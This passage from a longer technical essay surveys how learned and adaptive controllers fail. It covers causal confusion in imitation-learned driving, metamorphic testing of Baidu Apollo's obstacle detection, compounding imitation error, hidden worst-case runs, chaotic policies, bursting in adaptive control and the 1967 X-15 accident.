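Codevilla and colleagues found a similar fault in networks that drove cars using a camera image and the car's own speed. A stopped car in the training data was usually waiting at a red light or behind another vehicle, so zero speed nearly always went with no throttle. Some of the trained cars stopped and then stayed put until time ran out. This happened more often as the amount of training data grew, and the extra hours contained more waiting but little new variety. Most of the best overall results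 came from 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100.

Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image made it rely less on the speed input and raised success on empty streets in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) almost eliminated failures from running out of time by training part of the network explicitly to predict whether the car should move, but a few cars still stalled at traffic lights. It also found that the movement of other vehicles could get a stalled car going again. The remaining danger is therefore that a car stopped at a light will stay there after the light turns green if no other vehicle is moving, even though each of these conditions is common on its own.

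### One stray point

A network can also fail because a tiny change in its input changes its output sharply. In the autopilot example, the right command rises by 0.1 when e + r rises by 0.1, but once e + r is above 1.5, the network's command falls by 0.7. An obstacle detector's output can change even more abruptly, because it either reports an obstacle or doesn't. If a pedestrian's score is barely high enough to be reported, a slight change in the input can make the detector miss the pedestrian.

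Zhou and Sun's test of Baidu's Apollo software is the best-known demonstration of this in a real driving system. Nobody can write down the correct output for every lidar scan, so they used metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For the autopilot, reversing the sign of both inputs should reverse the rudder command. The network gives -1.9 when e and r are both -0.95, and -1.3 when both are +0.95. Both commands are negative, so a tester would know that something was wrong without knowing the right command, but only after trying those inputs.

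Zhou and Sun's rule for Apollo was that adding a few points outside the driving area should never reduce the number of obstacles detected inside it. Adding ten random points violated this rule in the 27 of 1,000 runs described earlier, and in 24 of those runs, one of the points was enough. Failures rose to 121 with 100 added points and 335 with 1,000, although even 1,000 points made up less than 1% of a typical scan. The software stopped detecting some cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

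The count of failures may be too low or too high. Zhou and Sun compared the number of obstacles, so they would have missed an error in which one obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. They would also have counted it as a failure if a false obstacle disappeared after they added the points, though that would hardly endanger anyone.

The points' effect is also puzzling because, according to Baidu's description of Apollo, an ordinary filter removes everything outside the driving area before the network receives the scan. Zhou and Sun ran the filter, the network and the code that draws boxes around obstacles as one system, so their results don't show how the extra points got through. The evidence that the network was at fault therefore comes partly from Baidu's reply, in which the company suggested further training on altered copies of the data.

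In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in Apollo's camera software. Its obstacle detection became inconsistent when they changed the brightness of particular parts of a scene.

### Does a rare input have to look strange?

Zhou and Sun considered failure on nearly ordinary data more serious than the problem that Lewis, Denning and Parnas discussed. If Zhou and Sun are right, watching for strange scenes isn't enough, because a dangerous input may look ordinary.

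D'Amour and colleagues mathematically analysed a simple kind of network as it becomes very large. Two such networks with different random weights have practically the same error on ordinary inputs. Yet for either one there is a small, fixed shift of the inputs that roughly triples its average squared error and barely affects the other. The shifted inputs are still close to ordinary ones, and most shifts of the same size in other directions do little harm. A network with thousands of inputs has an enormous number of possible directions, so random variation may go a long time without producing a harmful one.

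Whether Apollo failed on nearly ordinary data depends on how one measures similarity. Adding one point barely changes the number of points in a scan. But Zhou and Sun placed their points at random heights, with random brightness, and the training scans may seldom have contained a lone bright point in empty air. If so, the network failed on an unfamiliar combination, though the unfamiliar detail was too small for a person to care about. Counting such points in the training scans would help settle this.

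Apollo's lidar produces roughly ten scans a second. If every scan contained ten stray points as harmful as Zhou and Sun's random ones, an obstacle would vanish from a scan about every four seconds. Apollo's cars could hardly have driven with that many errors uncorrected. Real stray points may be less harmful than random ones, or Apollo's object-tracking software, which Zhou and Sun did not test, may keep track of obstacles that briefly vanish.

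### Do larger driving models have fewer of these faults?

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that large driving models cope better with new situations because their training covers far more of what happens on real roads. But it still recommends a second stage of training on rare, dangerous situations, because ordinary driving data contain too few of them.

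The image experiments of D'Amour and colleagues suggest caution about relying on larger networks. They repeated their experiment with 30 copies of a larger network that had already trained on about 300 million pictures. It did much better on damaged photographs, getting 46% of low-contrast ones correct against 9% for the smaller network. But the standard deviation between copies on those photographs rose from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, so the seed still affected how the larger network failed.

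More detailed inputs can make driving worse. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, trained networks that turn six camera images into a grid map of the surroundings and plan a path from it. With 10,000 grid cells, the car completed 36% of its simulated test routes. When they cut off the sides of the map and merged the rest into 375 cells, it completed 57%. The average error in copying the expert's path hardly changed, going from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They suspect that the finer map let the network memorise irrelevant landmarks, which would be the brake-light problem again, with thousands of possible misleading cues. Too little detail also hurt, and with 240 cells the car completed only 41% of the routes.

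More data helped Holtz and colleagues much more than it had helped Codevilla and colleagues, probably because the added data was more varied. Holtz and colleagues added thousands of routes sampled evenly across different situations in all the simulator's towns, whereas Codevilla and colleagues' 2019 networks had learned from one town. Performance kept improving up to the largest training set, and the final system completed 73% of the routes, against 55% with less data. It also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

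Simulation can fill some of the gaps in the training data. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) altered the recorded paths of real cars, generated the camera images the cars would have captured off course, and paired them with suitable corrections. Adding these cases to real data made three types of planner more robust. The equivalent for the autopilot would be to add examples where e + r is above 1.5, which would give the faulty unit a strong training signal.

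Causal confusion probably still occurs in the larger systems. Running a red light accounted for 19% of the failed runs of Holtz and colleagues' final system, or about 5% of all its runs. In one case, the car drove through a red light once the pedestrians had finished crossing. It had apparently learned to go when the pedestrians were gone, because in training the light was usually green by then.

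In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving networks in a simulator and then changed up to three conditions at once, such as the season, the time of day and the type of road. The effect of a combination wasn't simply the sum of the separate effects. Moving from the countryside to a city reduced success by about 31% on average, and so did moving from day to night, but making both changes together reduced it by only 29%. They suggest that city lights may help at night. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced success by 81%.

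Networks did much better with image features from large pretrained models. A network without them succeeded in 63% of runs after one change and 49% after three, while one using features from a model called BLIP-2 succeeded in 89% and 90%. BLIP-2 took over two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for driving, but a faster model called CLIP did almost as well.

One of their tests bears closely on new combinations of familiar parts. They trained a network with BLIP-2 features on the countryside by day, the countryside by night and the city by day, but never on the city by night. They then tested it with an animal on the road instead of another car, and it had not seen an animal in any of the training settings. It succeeded in 86.8% of runs in the city at night, compared with 87.5% in the city by day and 85.7% in the countryside at night. The new pairing did not visibly lower the success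 rate, which is good evidence that most unfamiliar combinations of familiar conditions are harmless to such a network. But each figure comes from about 100 runs of less than seven seconds, or about eleven minutes of driving in total, so a fault that appeared once in a thousand runs would probably not have shown up.

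## How does one wrong action become loss of control?

A controller's wrong output does harm only through the vehicle or ship it controls, and the same output can be trivial or disastrous depending on the situation. For example, if a car swerves half a metre, it does no harm on an empty road but may hit a lorry travelling beside it.

### The point of no return

Suppose a single number x describes the state of a plant, and the controller's job is to keep x at zero. At each step the plant follows this rule:

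next x = 1.2x + u

Here u is the controller's action, and the actuator can't deliver more than 0.5 in either direction. Without any action, x grows by 20% a step. At x = 2.5 that growth is 0.5 a step, the most the actuator can cancel. The plant is therefore in a recoverable state only while x is between -2.5 and 2.5.

If the controller wrongly applies +0.5 at x = 1.0, x rises to 1.7. Full correction at every later step then lowers it to 1.54, 1.35, 1.12 and so on, until it reaches zero on the seventh step. If the controller makes the same mistake at x = 1.8, x rises to 2.66. It then keeps growing, to 2.69, 2.73 and 2.78, despite full correction at every step, so even a perfect fallback controller would take over too late.

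A single full-strength mistake causes loss of control whenever x is above about 1.67. Starting from x = 0, it takes four in a row. Consecutive mistakes are therefore much more dangerous than the same number scattered over a voyage. Recovery from near the edge is also slow. From x = 2.49, the controller needs 31 steps to return to zero, and one full-strength mistake in any of the first 25 would cause loss of control.

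### Weak actuators and late commands

The limit of 2.5 depends on the actuator as well as the plant. An actuator with half the strength would halve it to 1.25.

Delay also shrinks the range of recoverable states, because x keeps growing while the plant waits for the command. If the actuator does nothing in the meantime, the limits are:

| Steps before a command takes effect | Largest recoverable x |
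|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

In the Uber crash in Tempe, the car needed 41 metres to stop, plus the roughly 20 metres it travelled during a programmed one-second pause before braking. Braking could therefore prevent a collision only if the car recognised the danger at least 61 metres away.

Training can also make a controller depend on a particular actuator limit. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, a 2018 study of how randomness in a controller's actions affects training, found that controllers trained with very random actions were prone to rely too heavily on the simulator capping excessive commands. Such a controller might behave quite differently on a machine with a stronger or weaker actuator.

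### Why copying errors compound

A good human operator would keep x near zero almost all the time, so a network trained to copy that operator would see few examples of x = 1.7. If a small mistake takes the plant there, the network's next action is more likely to be wrong too. That action may then take the plant to a state even less like the training examples, a process researchers call compounding error.

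In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved that if each step costs between 0 and 1, the network's total cost exceeds its teacher's by at most T²ε. Here T is the number of steps, and ε is the chance per step that the network disagrees with its teacher, measured on the teacher's own runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

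The square comes from multiplying the number of chances to make a first mistake by the number of steps in which that mistake can cause errors. Suppose a network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making its first mistake at each step, and a run lasts 1,000 steps, a little over three minutes at five decisions a second. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the network would average 0.1 mistakes per run. The upper bound on the average is 100. If the network gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the average is about 48.

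The mistakes behind that average are spread very unevenly across runs. About 90% of the runs contain none, and the rest contain about 500 each. Someone who watched a few runs would probably conclude that the network had copied its teacher perfectly.

### Collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). They first train a network on the teacher's runs. Then they let the network steer, record the states it reaches, and ask the teacher what the network should have done in each. They add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the network on all of it, and repeat.

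One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart could fall off a track floating in space. Five times a second, the controller calculated a steering angle as a weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken picture of the game. When it learned only from a human player's laps, adding more laps didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 examples, the kart never fell off.

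The same thing happened in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, because its training data had no examples of the teacher getting out of that position. DAgger added those positions to the data, and the copy learned to escape.

DAgger can replace the T²ε bound with uTε, where ε is now measured in the states the learner reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. In the example plant, a mistake at x = 1.0 adds a modest amount, but one at x = 1.8 adds the cost of losing the plant for the rest of the run, because it leaves the plant where even the teacher cannot recover it.

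DAgger requires someone to let a half-trained controller go off course, which is fine in a game but dangerous on a motorway. It also collects corrections only for states that come up during training. If the training runs never include an empty freighter moving slowly in a following gale, DAgger won't collect corrections for that case.

### When errors grow slowly, and when they explode

More recent work suggests that the square of T is often too pessimistic, but it can also be far too optimistic.

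*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more encouraging result for plain copying with log loss, a training score that heavily penalises a network for giving a low probability to the teacher's action. The result assumes that the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, that one network handles every step, and that some setting of its weights matches the teacher exactly. Under these assumptions, the bound on how much worse the copy can perform than the teacher grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward for a run also has a fixed maximum, the bound doesn't grow with T at all. These bounds come from considering whether the copy departs from the teacher anywhere in a run, instead of adding up the worst consequences of each step.

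Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Longer runs didn't increase the copy's shortfall, and in the game they slightly reduced it. The researchers still think collecting corrections probably helps in practice, for reasons that existing theory describes poorly.

Steering is a harder case because a rudder angle can take any value. A network can learn to choose nearly the same angle as its teacher, but it will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that theories which count exact matches therefore don't apply to this kind of copying.

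A copy's error can provably grow exponentially even when the plant is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. In the proof's worst case, when a smooth copy with no randomness is used for T steps, its error is about 1.05^T times its error on the teacher's runs, up to a ceiling and ignoring constant factors. That is about 130 times after 100 steps and 17,000 times after 200. If the plant can be unstable, the factor is 2^T, or about a million after 20 steps, and no method that learns from the teacher's runs alone can avoid this growth in every case.

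The proof uses two plants that look identical in the demonstrations. The teacher never strays in a certain direction, so the data doesn't show how to correct a deviation that way. In one example, each step multiplies such a deviation by 1.5 + a in the first plant and by -0.875 + a in the second, where a is the strength of the copy's correction. Setting a to -1.5 cancels the deviation in the first plant, and setting it to 0.875 cancels it in the second. Because the data can't distinguish the plants, the copy must use the same a for both. The safest compromise, about -0.31, makes the deviation grow in size by 19% a step in either plant.

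Both plants would settle if the controller did nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the teacher. In a simulation of a plant built this way, a controller that sent no commands had larger errors at first but eventually did better than every trained copy.

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed these examples as worst cases, and the walking robot shows that errors don't always grow exponentially when actions are continuous. The result for unstable plants also requires a plant with many state variables, so it doesn't cover the one-number example above. The researchers found that varied demonstrations prevent the exponential growth, for example when the teacher's actions include random noise that pushes the plant off course. In their simulations it also helped to have the network output four or eight actions at a time and carry them all out, though a vehicle that did this would react more slowly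 to anything new.

### Bad runs behind a good average

Controllers trained by trial and error experience the results of their own mistakes during training, but they can still get stuck in bad behaviour. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for such behaviour in two standard simulated tasks. One is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The other, cartpole swing-up, is to do the same with a pole attached to a moving cart while keeping the cart on its track.

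The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to build up momentum by swinging it. According to the simulator's equations, gravity overpowers the motor once the pendulum leans more than about 24° from upright. The score falls with every step the pendulum spends away from upright and doesn't fall while the pendulum stands still at the top.

For each task they trained a large network by reinforcement learning. They then made simpler versions of it, which were a network with only 10 or 25 neurons and short formulas that an evolutionary search fitted to the large network's actions. They then tuned the formulas to raise their average score. They also tested a formula for the pendulum that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021.

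To find bad runs, they used an evolutionary search over starting states. The program simulates a batch of starts, keeps those with the largest penalties, tries new starts near them and repeats. In the pendulum's original simulator, it found these:

| Pendulum controller | Average score, 200 steps | Worst run found, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | -149 | -426 |
| 10-neuron network | -157 | -927 |
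| Landajuela's formula | -150 | -874 |
| Cyranka and colleagues' own formulas | -165 and -207 | -9,870 |

The longer runs don't explain the gap, since a controller that has settled the pendulum stops losing points. The large network and Landajuela's formula have almost the same average, but the formula's worst run is twice as bad.

The score of -9,870 is probably less alarming than it looks. A pendulum that hangs motionless for the whole run would get exactly that score, and both of their formulas give zero torque in that position. Judging from the equations, a slight push would start it swinging.

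An average can easily hide bad runs. Suppose one start in 1,000 scores -5,000 and the rest average -150, with the same spread as Landajuela's formula. A test of 100 random starts has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. The bad start lowers the true average by only about five points, which is less than the nine or so points by which the average of 100 runs typically varies by chance.

### What the computer proved

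Cyranka and colleagues also changed the simulator, which advances time in small steps. They shortened the steps or used a slightly different rule for updating the position that approximates the same physics. With the new rule, the average for Landajuela's formula fell from -150 to -703, while the large network's average barely changed.

Under Landajuela's formula, the pendulum can provably keep swinging forever without settling. This happens under both rules when the time steps are between 0.001 and 0.01 seconds. In the original simulator, which used coarser steps of 0.05 seconds, all 100 plotted runs settled. The endless swings are therefore probably not an artefact of crude simulation. The coarser steps may instead have hidden them, though shortening the steps also made the controller act more often.

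The proofs treat every state in a repeating swing as an unknown. The simulator must turn each state into the next, and the last state back into the first. A computer finds an approximate solution, then calculates a bound Y on how far it is from satisfying these conditions and a number Z for how far the equations depart from a linear approximation nearby. If Z is below 1, an exact solution lies within Y / (1 - Z) of the approximate one, provided that this distance stays inside the region the computer checked. For example, if Y is one billionth and Z is 0.5, the exact swing is within two billionths of the approximate one. The computer stores each number as a range that must contain the true value, so rounding can't create a false solution.

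The researchers proved that the large network also has a repeating motion in the cartpole task, which they believed was the first such proof for a deep network. In that motion, the pole only sways slightly near upright. They found a more worrying run after halving the time step and using the other updating rule. With these settings, the network averaged 761 out of a possible 1,000 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of only 18. But the search found a run that scored -396,075 over 2,000 steps, on a scale that also penalised speed. The search ignored the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track, so the size of the score matters less than the fact that the cart ran away. They couldn't prove the exact score, because the ranges widen too much as they pass through a large network thousands of times.

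### Why did the simpler controllers do worse?

The formulas had the most bad runs, the large networks generally had the fewest, and the small networks were usually in between. Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that controllers with more adjustable parameters are more robust, but they don't establish why.

One possible reason is that a short formula is too inflexible. Tuning it to do better from common starting states may make it worse from rare ones, while a large network can adjust its response to each separately. Landajuela's formula also divides by a quantity that reaches zero when the pendulum is horizontal, which is likely to cause problems. But the paper's own pendulum formulas contain no such division and still produce endless swings.

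Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and the simpler controllers were copies of the large networks, so copying may have caused some of the damage. The results don't show that a ship's textbook autopilot is less safe than a network. Engineers can analyse that autopilot on paper, whereas a formula that an evolutionary search has fitted to a network's actions comes with no such analysis and may be unsafe even if it is short.

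### Half a thousandth of a degree

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how strongly trained controllers react to tiny changes in the starting state. In one simulation, they changed the starting torso angle of a two-legged walking robot by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, the runs with and without the change had clearly diverged, and their total scores differed considerably.

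The standard measure of this sensitivity is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. A small difference between two runs changes by a factor of about e^λ per step, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. When differences grow but the motion stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless.

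Young and Pugeault tested controllers trained with three common methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks. Without control, λ was zero in every task, so any chaos came from the controller and the simulated system acting on each other. SAC and TD3 produced stable behaviour on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but Dreamer V3 was slightly chaotic even on those. All three were chaotic when they controlled the walking robot or a running robot with 18 state variables.

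For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, λ was about 0.16, which gives a Lyapunov time of roughly six steps. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in 57 steps.

A controller can behave chaotically and still keep control. That walking robot scored 949 out of 1,000 on average, and two runs can differ in the timing of every stride without either robot falling. But nobody can predict exactly what such a controller will do a few seconds ahead. Chaos also makes accidents harder to investigate, because a simulation that starts from slightly rounded sensor logs may not reproduce the failure.

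Young and Pugeault reduced the problem by having Dreamer V3 predict three possible futures during training and penalising it when they spread apart. This cut λ from 0.169 to 0.065 when the robot had to stand, but only from 0.161 to 0.141 when it had to walk, and λ rose in one of the pole tasks. With noisy sensors, the altered version scored better than the original on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two.

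Small changes to the weights can matter as much as small changes to the state, so a slight update to a controller that works well may make it work badly. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, a 2023 study of networks trained by copying, found that the reward could vary by more than half its maximum between very similar sets of weights. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a mathematical account of how such abrupt changes in reward can arise in reinforcement learning.

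### From simulated robots to vehicles

None of these experiments used a real car or ship, so we can infer little from their error growth rates about how fast a vehicle would get into trouble. In the autopilot equation from the first section, the ship's heading error doesn't keep growing on its own as the error in the example plant does. If a one-second rudder error turns the ship by one degree and the rudder then returns to the middle, the ship stops turning and stays one degree off course. At 5 metres per second, it drifts about 300 metres sideways in an hour, which leaves plenty of time to correct the error in open water but perhaps not in a narrow channel.

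A car has much less time than a ship. At 30 metres per second, a one-degree heading error moves it sideways by half a metre every second, so a car with 90 centimetres to spare leaves its lane in under two seconds. For both vehicles, the point of no return depends on what is nearby as well as on the steering, so a test on an empty lake or track can't show where that point lies in traffic.

The effect of changing the simulator is probably the most relevant finding for vehicles, since every real vehicle differs from its simulator. Engineers who train a ship controller on one mathematical model could easily miss a bad motion that appears only with a slightly different hull or time step. Real wind and waves might push the ship out of such a motion or into one.

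The walking robot's chaotic behavior probably carries over less well to vehicles and ships. The robot's feet repeatedly hit the ground, and a tiny difference in timing can change the next step. Holding a ship's heading is more like balancing a pole, a task on which SAC and TD3 were stable. Driving in traffic may fall in between, because a small difference in a car's estimate of a gap can determine whether it pulls out ahead of another car or waits.

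## How can a controller that keeps learning fail after a long quiet spell?

Engineers usually freeze a learned controller after training, as Unar did with the ship networks of the 1990s. Its faults then stay the same throughout its service. Adaptive controllers keep adjusting themselves while they steer. This helps when the vehicle or ship changes, for example when a ship takes on cargo. But an adaptive controller can also develop a new fault in service, and calm conditions can cause it.

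### A thousand quiet steps

Suppose a plant follows the rule next y = 1.5y + u, and the controller applies u = -ky to keep y at zero. Each step then multiplies y by 1.5 - k, so y shrinks only if k is between 0.5 and 2.5. The best value is 1.5, which removes any error in one step.

An adaptive controller has to estimate the plant's growth factor, which is actually 1.5. It subtracts its own action u from the next reading, divides by the current reading y, and sets k to the result. Suppose outside disturbances add or subtract up to 0.001 at each step. When y is 1, the estimate falls between 1.499 and 1.501. When y is 0.001, it can fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5, which makes it almost useless for setting k.

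To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the controller gets a usable estimate only when y reaches 1. Until then, a small bias, such as a slight sensor offset, lowers k by 0.001 a step. If y is still about 0.001 when k reaches 0.5, this happens:

| Step | k | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1,060 | 0.44 | 0.006 |
| 1,100 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1,120 | 0.38 | 1.0 |

At step 1,120, the data are finally good enough for the controller to set k back to 1.5. The error disappears at the next step, and k starts to drift again. Control engineers call this pattern bursting. Halving the bias would double the length of the quiet spell, but it wouldn't prevent the burst. Someone who watched only y would see nothing wrong for the first 1,000 steps, although the drift in k would be visible from the start.

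Real adaptive controllers usually correct their parameters gradually, so k may recover only part of the way and the next burst may come sooner.

### How varied do the inputs have to be?

Bursting can happen because quiet data don't determine the parameters. Data that determine them are called persistently exciting. Under the standard definition, which Tsakalis (1997) uses in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, the signals must carry at least a fixed amount of energy in every direction over every stretch of a certain length. With one parameter, the sum of y² over each stretch must stay above a fixed minimum.

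Large signals aren't enough for a controller to estimate several parameters. In the ship equation from the first section, K sets the final turn rate and T sets how quickly the ship approaches it. A long, steady turn lets the controller estimate K but not T, because T multiplies the change in turn rate, which is zero. The ship has to start and stop turning for the controller to estimate both.

Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used estimation methods can burst, and attributed this to a lack of persistent excitation. Espana and Praly (1993) later qualified that explanation and connected intermittent bursts with chaos.

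A second weakness is that the controller's model always leaves something out. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) cite counterexamples by Rohrs and colleagues, in which small lags missing from the model made adaptive controllers unstable. In the example plant, if each command takes effect one step late, only values of k between 0.5 and 1.0 are stable. The value of 1.5, which is ideal without the delay, now makes y grow, so a controller that correctly estimates the growth factor but ignores the delay will destabilise the plant. According to Kokotovic and colleagues, the slow drift into instability doesn't occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

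### A tiny disturbance and a large burst

Tsakalis proved that bursts can occur with any adjustment rule that finds the right parameters from varied, undisturbed data and changes its estimates at a limited speed. This class of rules is very wide, so a better rule may not solve the problem.

The proof starts with signals that are varied but tiny. A tiny disturbance can then make the plant look exactly like a different one. In the example, a disturbance equal to -y makes the growth factor look like 0.5, and the controller learns the wrong value. Once the signals become large, the disturbance is too small to hide the difference, and the error jumps. The size of the jump depends on the size of the signals and on how far the parameters drifted. A smaller disturbance doesn't make the worst burst much smaller, because it can cause the same drift when the signals are even smaller.

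Tsakalis also simulated a burst. The plant's output changed at a rate equal to the command plus a disturbance, and the right controller multiplied the output by -1. For 85 time units, the target signal was small and the disturbance drove the learning controller's multiplier to nearly +4. Then, for 15 time units, the disturbance stopped and the target rose to 1. With the multiplier near +4, the output grew faster as it got larger, which produced a large burst. The bursts didn't die out as the cycle repeated.

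The simulation shows that several successful cycles of adaptation don't guarantee that the next one will be safe. Tsakalis chose the disturbance to cause trouble, so the simulation doesn't show how often bursts occur in practice.

### What the remedies cost

The usual remedies limit what the controller can learn from poor data. One is a dead zone, which stops adjustment whenever the error is too small to distinguish from a disturbance. In Tsakalis's simulation, the disturbance never exceeded 0.5 and the dead zone had a threshold of 0.6. The bursts became much smaller, but the controller also stopped correcting some real errors. During the periods with a target of 1, its peak error was close to 2.

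A dead zone also requires a reliable upper limit on the disturbance. It gives much less protection if the plant itself changes during a quiet spell, because the controller's parameters stay fixed while their correct values change. The mismatch then shows up when the next large signal arrives.

Another remedy is leakage, which pulls each parameter slightly towards a preset value at every step. If k moves 1% of the way towards 1.5 each step, the bias in the example can lower it only to 1.4, which is safe. But if the plant's growth factor has risen to 2.8 and the controller has learned this, k must stay above 1.8. The bias alone would take 1,000 quiet steps to lower k to 1.8, while the bias and leakage together would take about 125. Leakage therefore protects against bursts when the plant behaves as the designer expected, but can make a burst come sooner if the plant has changed.

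Engineers can also limit the parameters. Keeping k between 1.0 and 2.0 rules out the burst in the example, but if the growth factor rose to 3.2, no permitted value of k would keep the system stable. Tsakalis's simulated controller also had limits, but they allowed its multiplier a range of -4 to 4, which was too wide to help.

Tsakalis tested a refinement that narrows the bounds as data arrive, so the parameters can't drift back into a region the data have ruled out. After the first few cycles it largely suppressed the bursts, and its error still went to zero when the disturbance stopped. However, it needs more computing and a limit on the disturbance that holds at every moment. If that limit is wrong, the bounds can become inconsistent and the method has to start again. It also assumes the plant doesn't change, which removes much of the reason for using an adaptive controller.

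The most direct remedy is to move the controls on purpose to produce better data. A ship could keep weaving slightly, but this wears the steering gear and wastes fuel.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. The air at the top of its flights was so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect, but minutes later the plane was back in dense air. A fixed gain, the number by which a controller multiplies an error, couldn't suit both conditions equally well.

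The third X-15 had a controller called the MH-96, which set its own gain. A high gain made the plane follow the pilot's commands closely. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the control system began a small oscillation on the verge of instability, which marked the highest safe gain. It lowered the gain whenever the oscillation grew past a preset size.

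That method works only if the controller can detect the oscillation. The X-15's mechanical linkages had some slack, so very small movements didn't get through. When there was little motion, the gain drifted above the safe value. The controls then shook briefly when a larger movement took up the slack. Engineers slowed the actuators and made the controller reduce its gain faster, which practically eliminated the shaking.

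Pilots liked the system and generally didn't notice when the gain was too high or too low. NASA considered the aircraft superior to the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But on two flights it briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the incident NASA describes in detail, the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the safe value, when the pilot made a fairly modest command. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control used up all their available movement, leaving none for roll. The large signals also prevented the gain adjuster from detecting the oscillation, and it raised the gain further.

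### The accident of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of the aircraft's 65th and last flight. The plane left the B-52 just after 10:30, with Major Michael Adams at the controls. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. The experiment had worked at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested the motor for the conditions higher up (NASA, 2015).

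Warning lights came on, and Adams lost the automatic damping of pitch and roll. The plane slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Its main attitude instrument had two modes and didn't clearly show which was in use, and Adams probably read it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers had signs of trouble but told him he was in good shape. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

The plane came out of the spin after 29 seconds, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second, which prevented the plane from pulling out of the dive. The plane began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

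Barshi and colleagues blame the untested motor, not the self-adjusting gain, for starting the accident. They think the flight would probably have been recoverable if the ground controllers had ended the mission early. They also think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. But after he had come out of the spin, the oscillation ended his chance of recovery.

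The accident only partly resembles bursting. The MH-96 could raise its gain in thin air because the control surfaces had too little effect to produce the warning oscillation, much as k goes uncorrected when y is small. But the X-15 then went through an electrical failure, a spin and a dive, so its last flight was not quiet. NASA treats the accident as a combination of faults that engineers had considered harmless individually, including the control system's tendency to oscillate.

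### What the later analyses add

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the plane and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effect in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated plane drifted about 15° off its heading, entered a spinning dive and developed an oscillation in the gain. Unlike the real plane, it didn't rock its wings too far before the spin or recover from it.

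They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the fault, and the plane completed its manoeuvre. When a control surface reaches the limit of its movement, the new controller calculates how much of the error the limit caused and doesn't adjust its parameters for that part. This addresses a weakness of the MH-96, which could raise its gain in response to signals that had reached their limits.

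Their conclusion that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe goes much too far, because they assumed the 80% loss and worked without flight recordings. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more cautious in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, describing how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) is a better guide to what happened because it uses reconstructed flight data and examines the electrical, control and instrument failures together.

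NASA also found that describing-function analysis, an older method, could explain the oscillation. Engineers use it to approximate how a part with slack or a speed limit responds to a steady wave, and then to look for a wave that would sustain itself around the control loop. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, said designers relying only on simulation might have missed this case.

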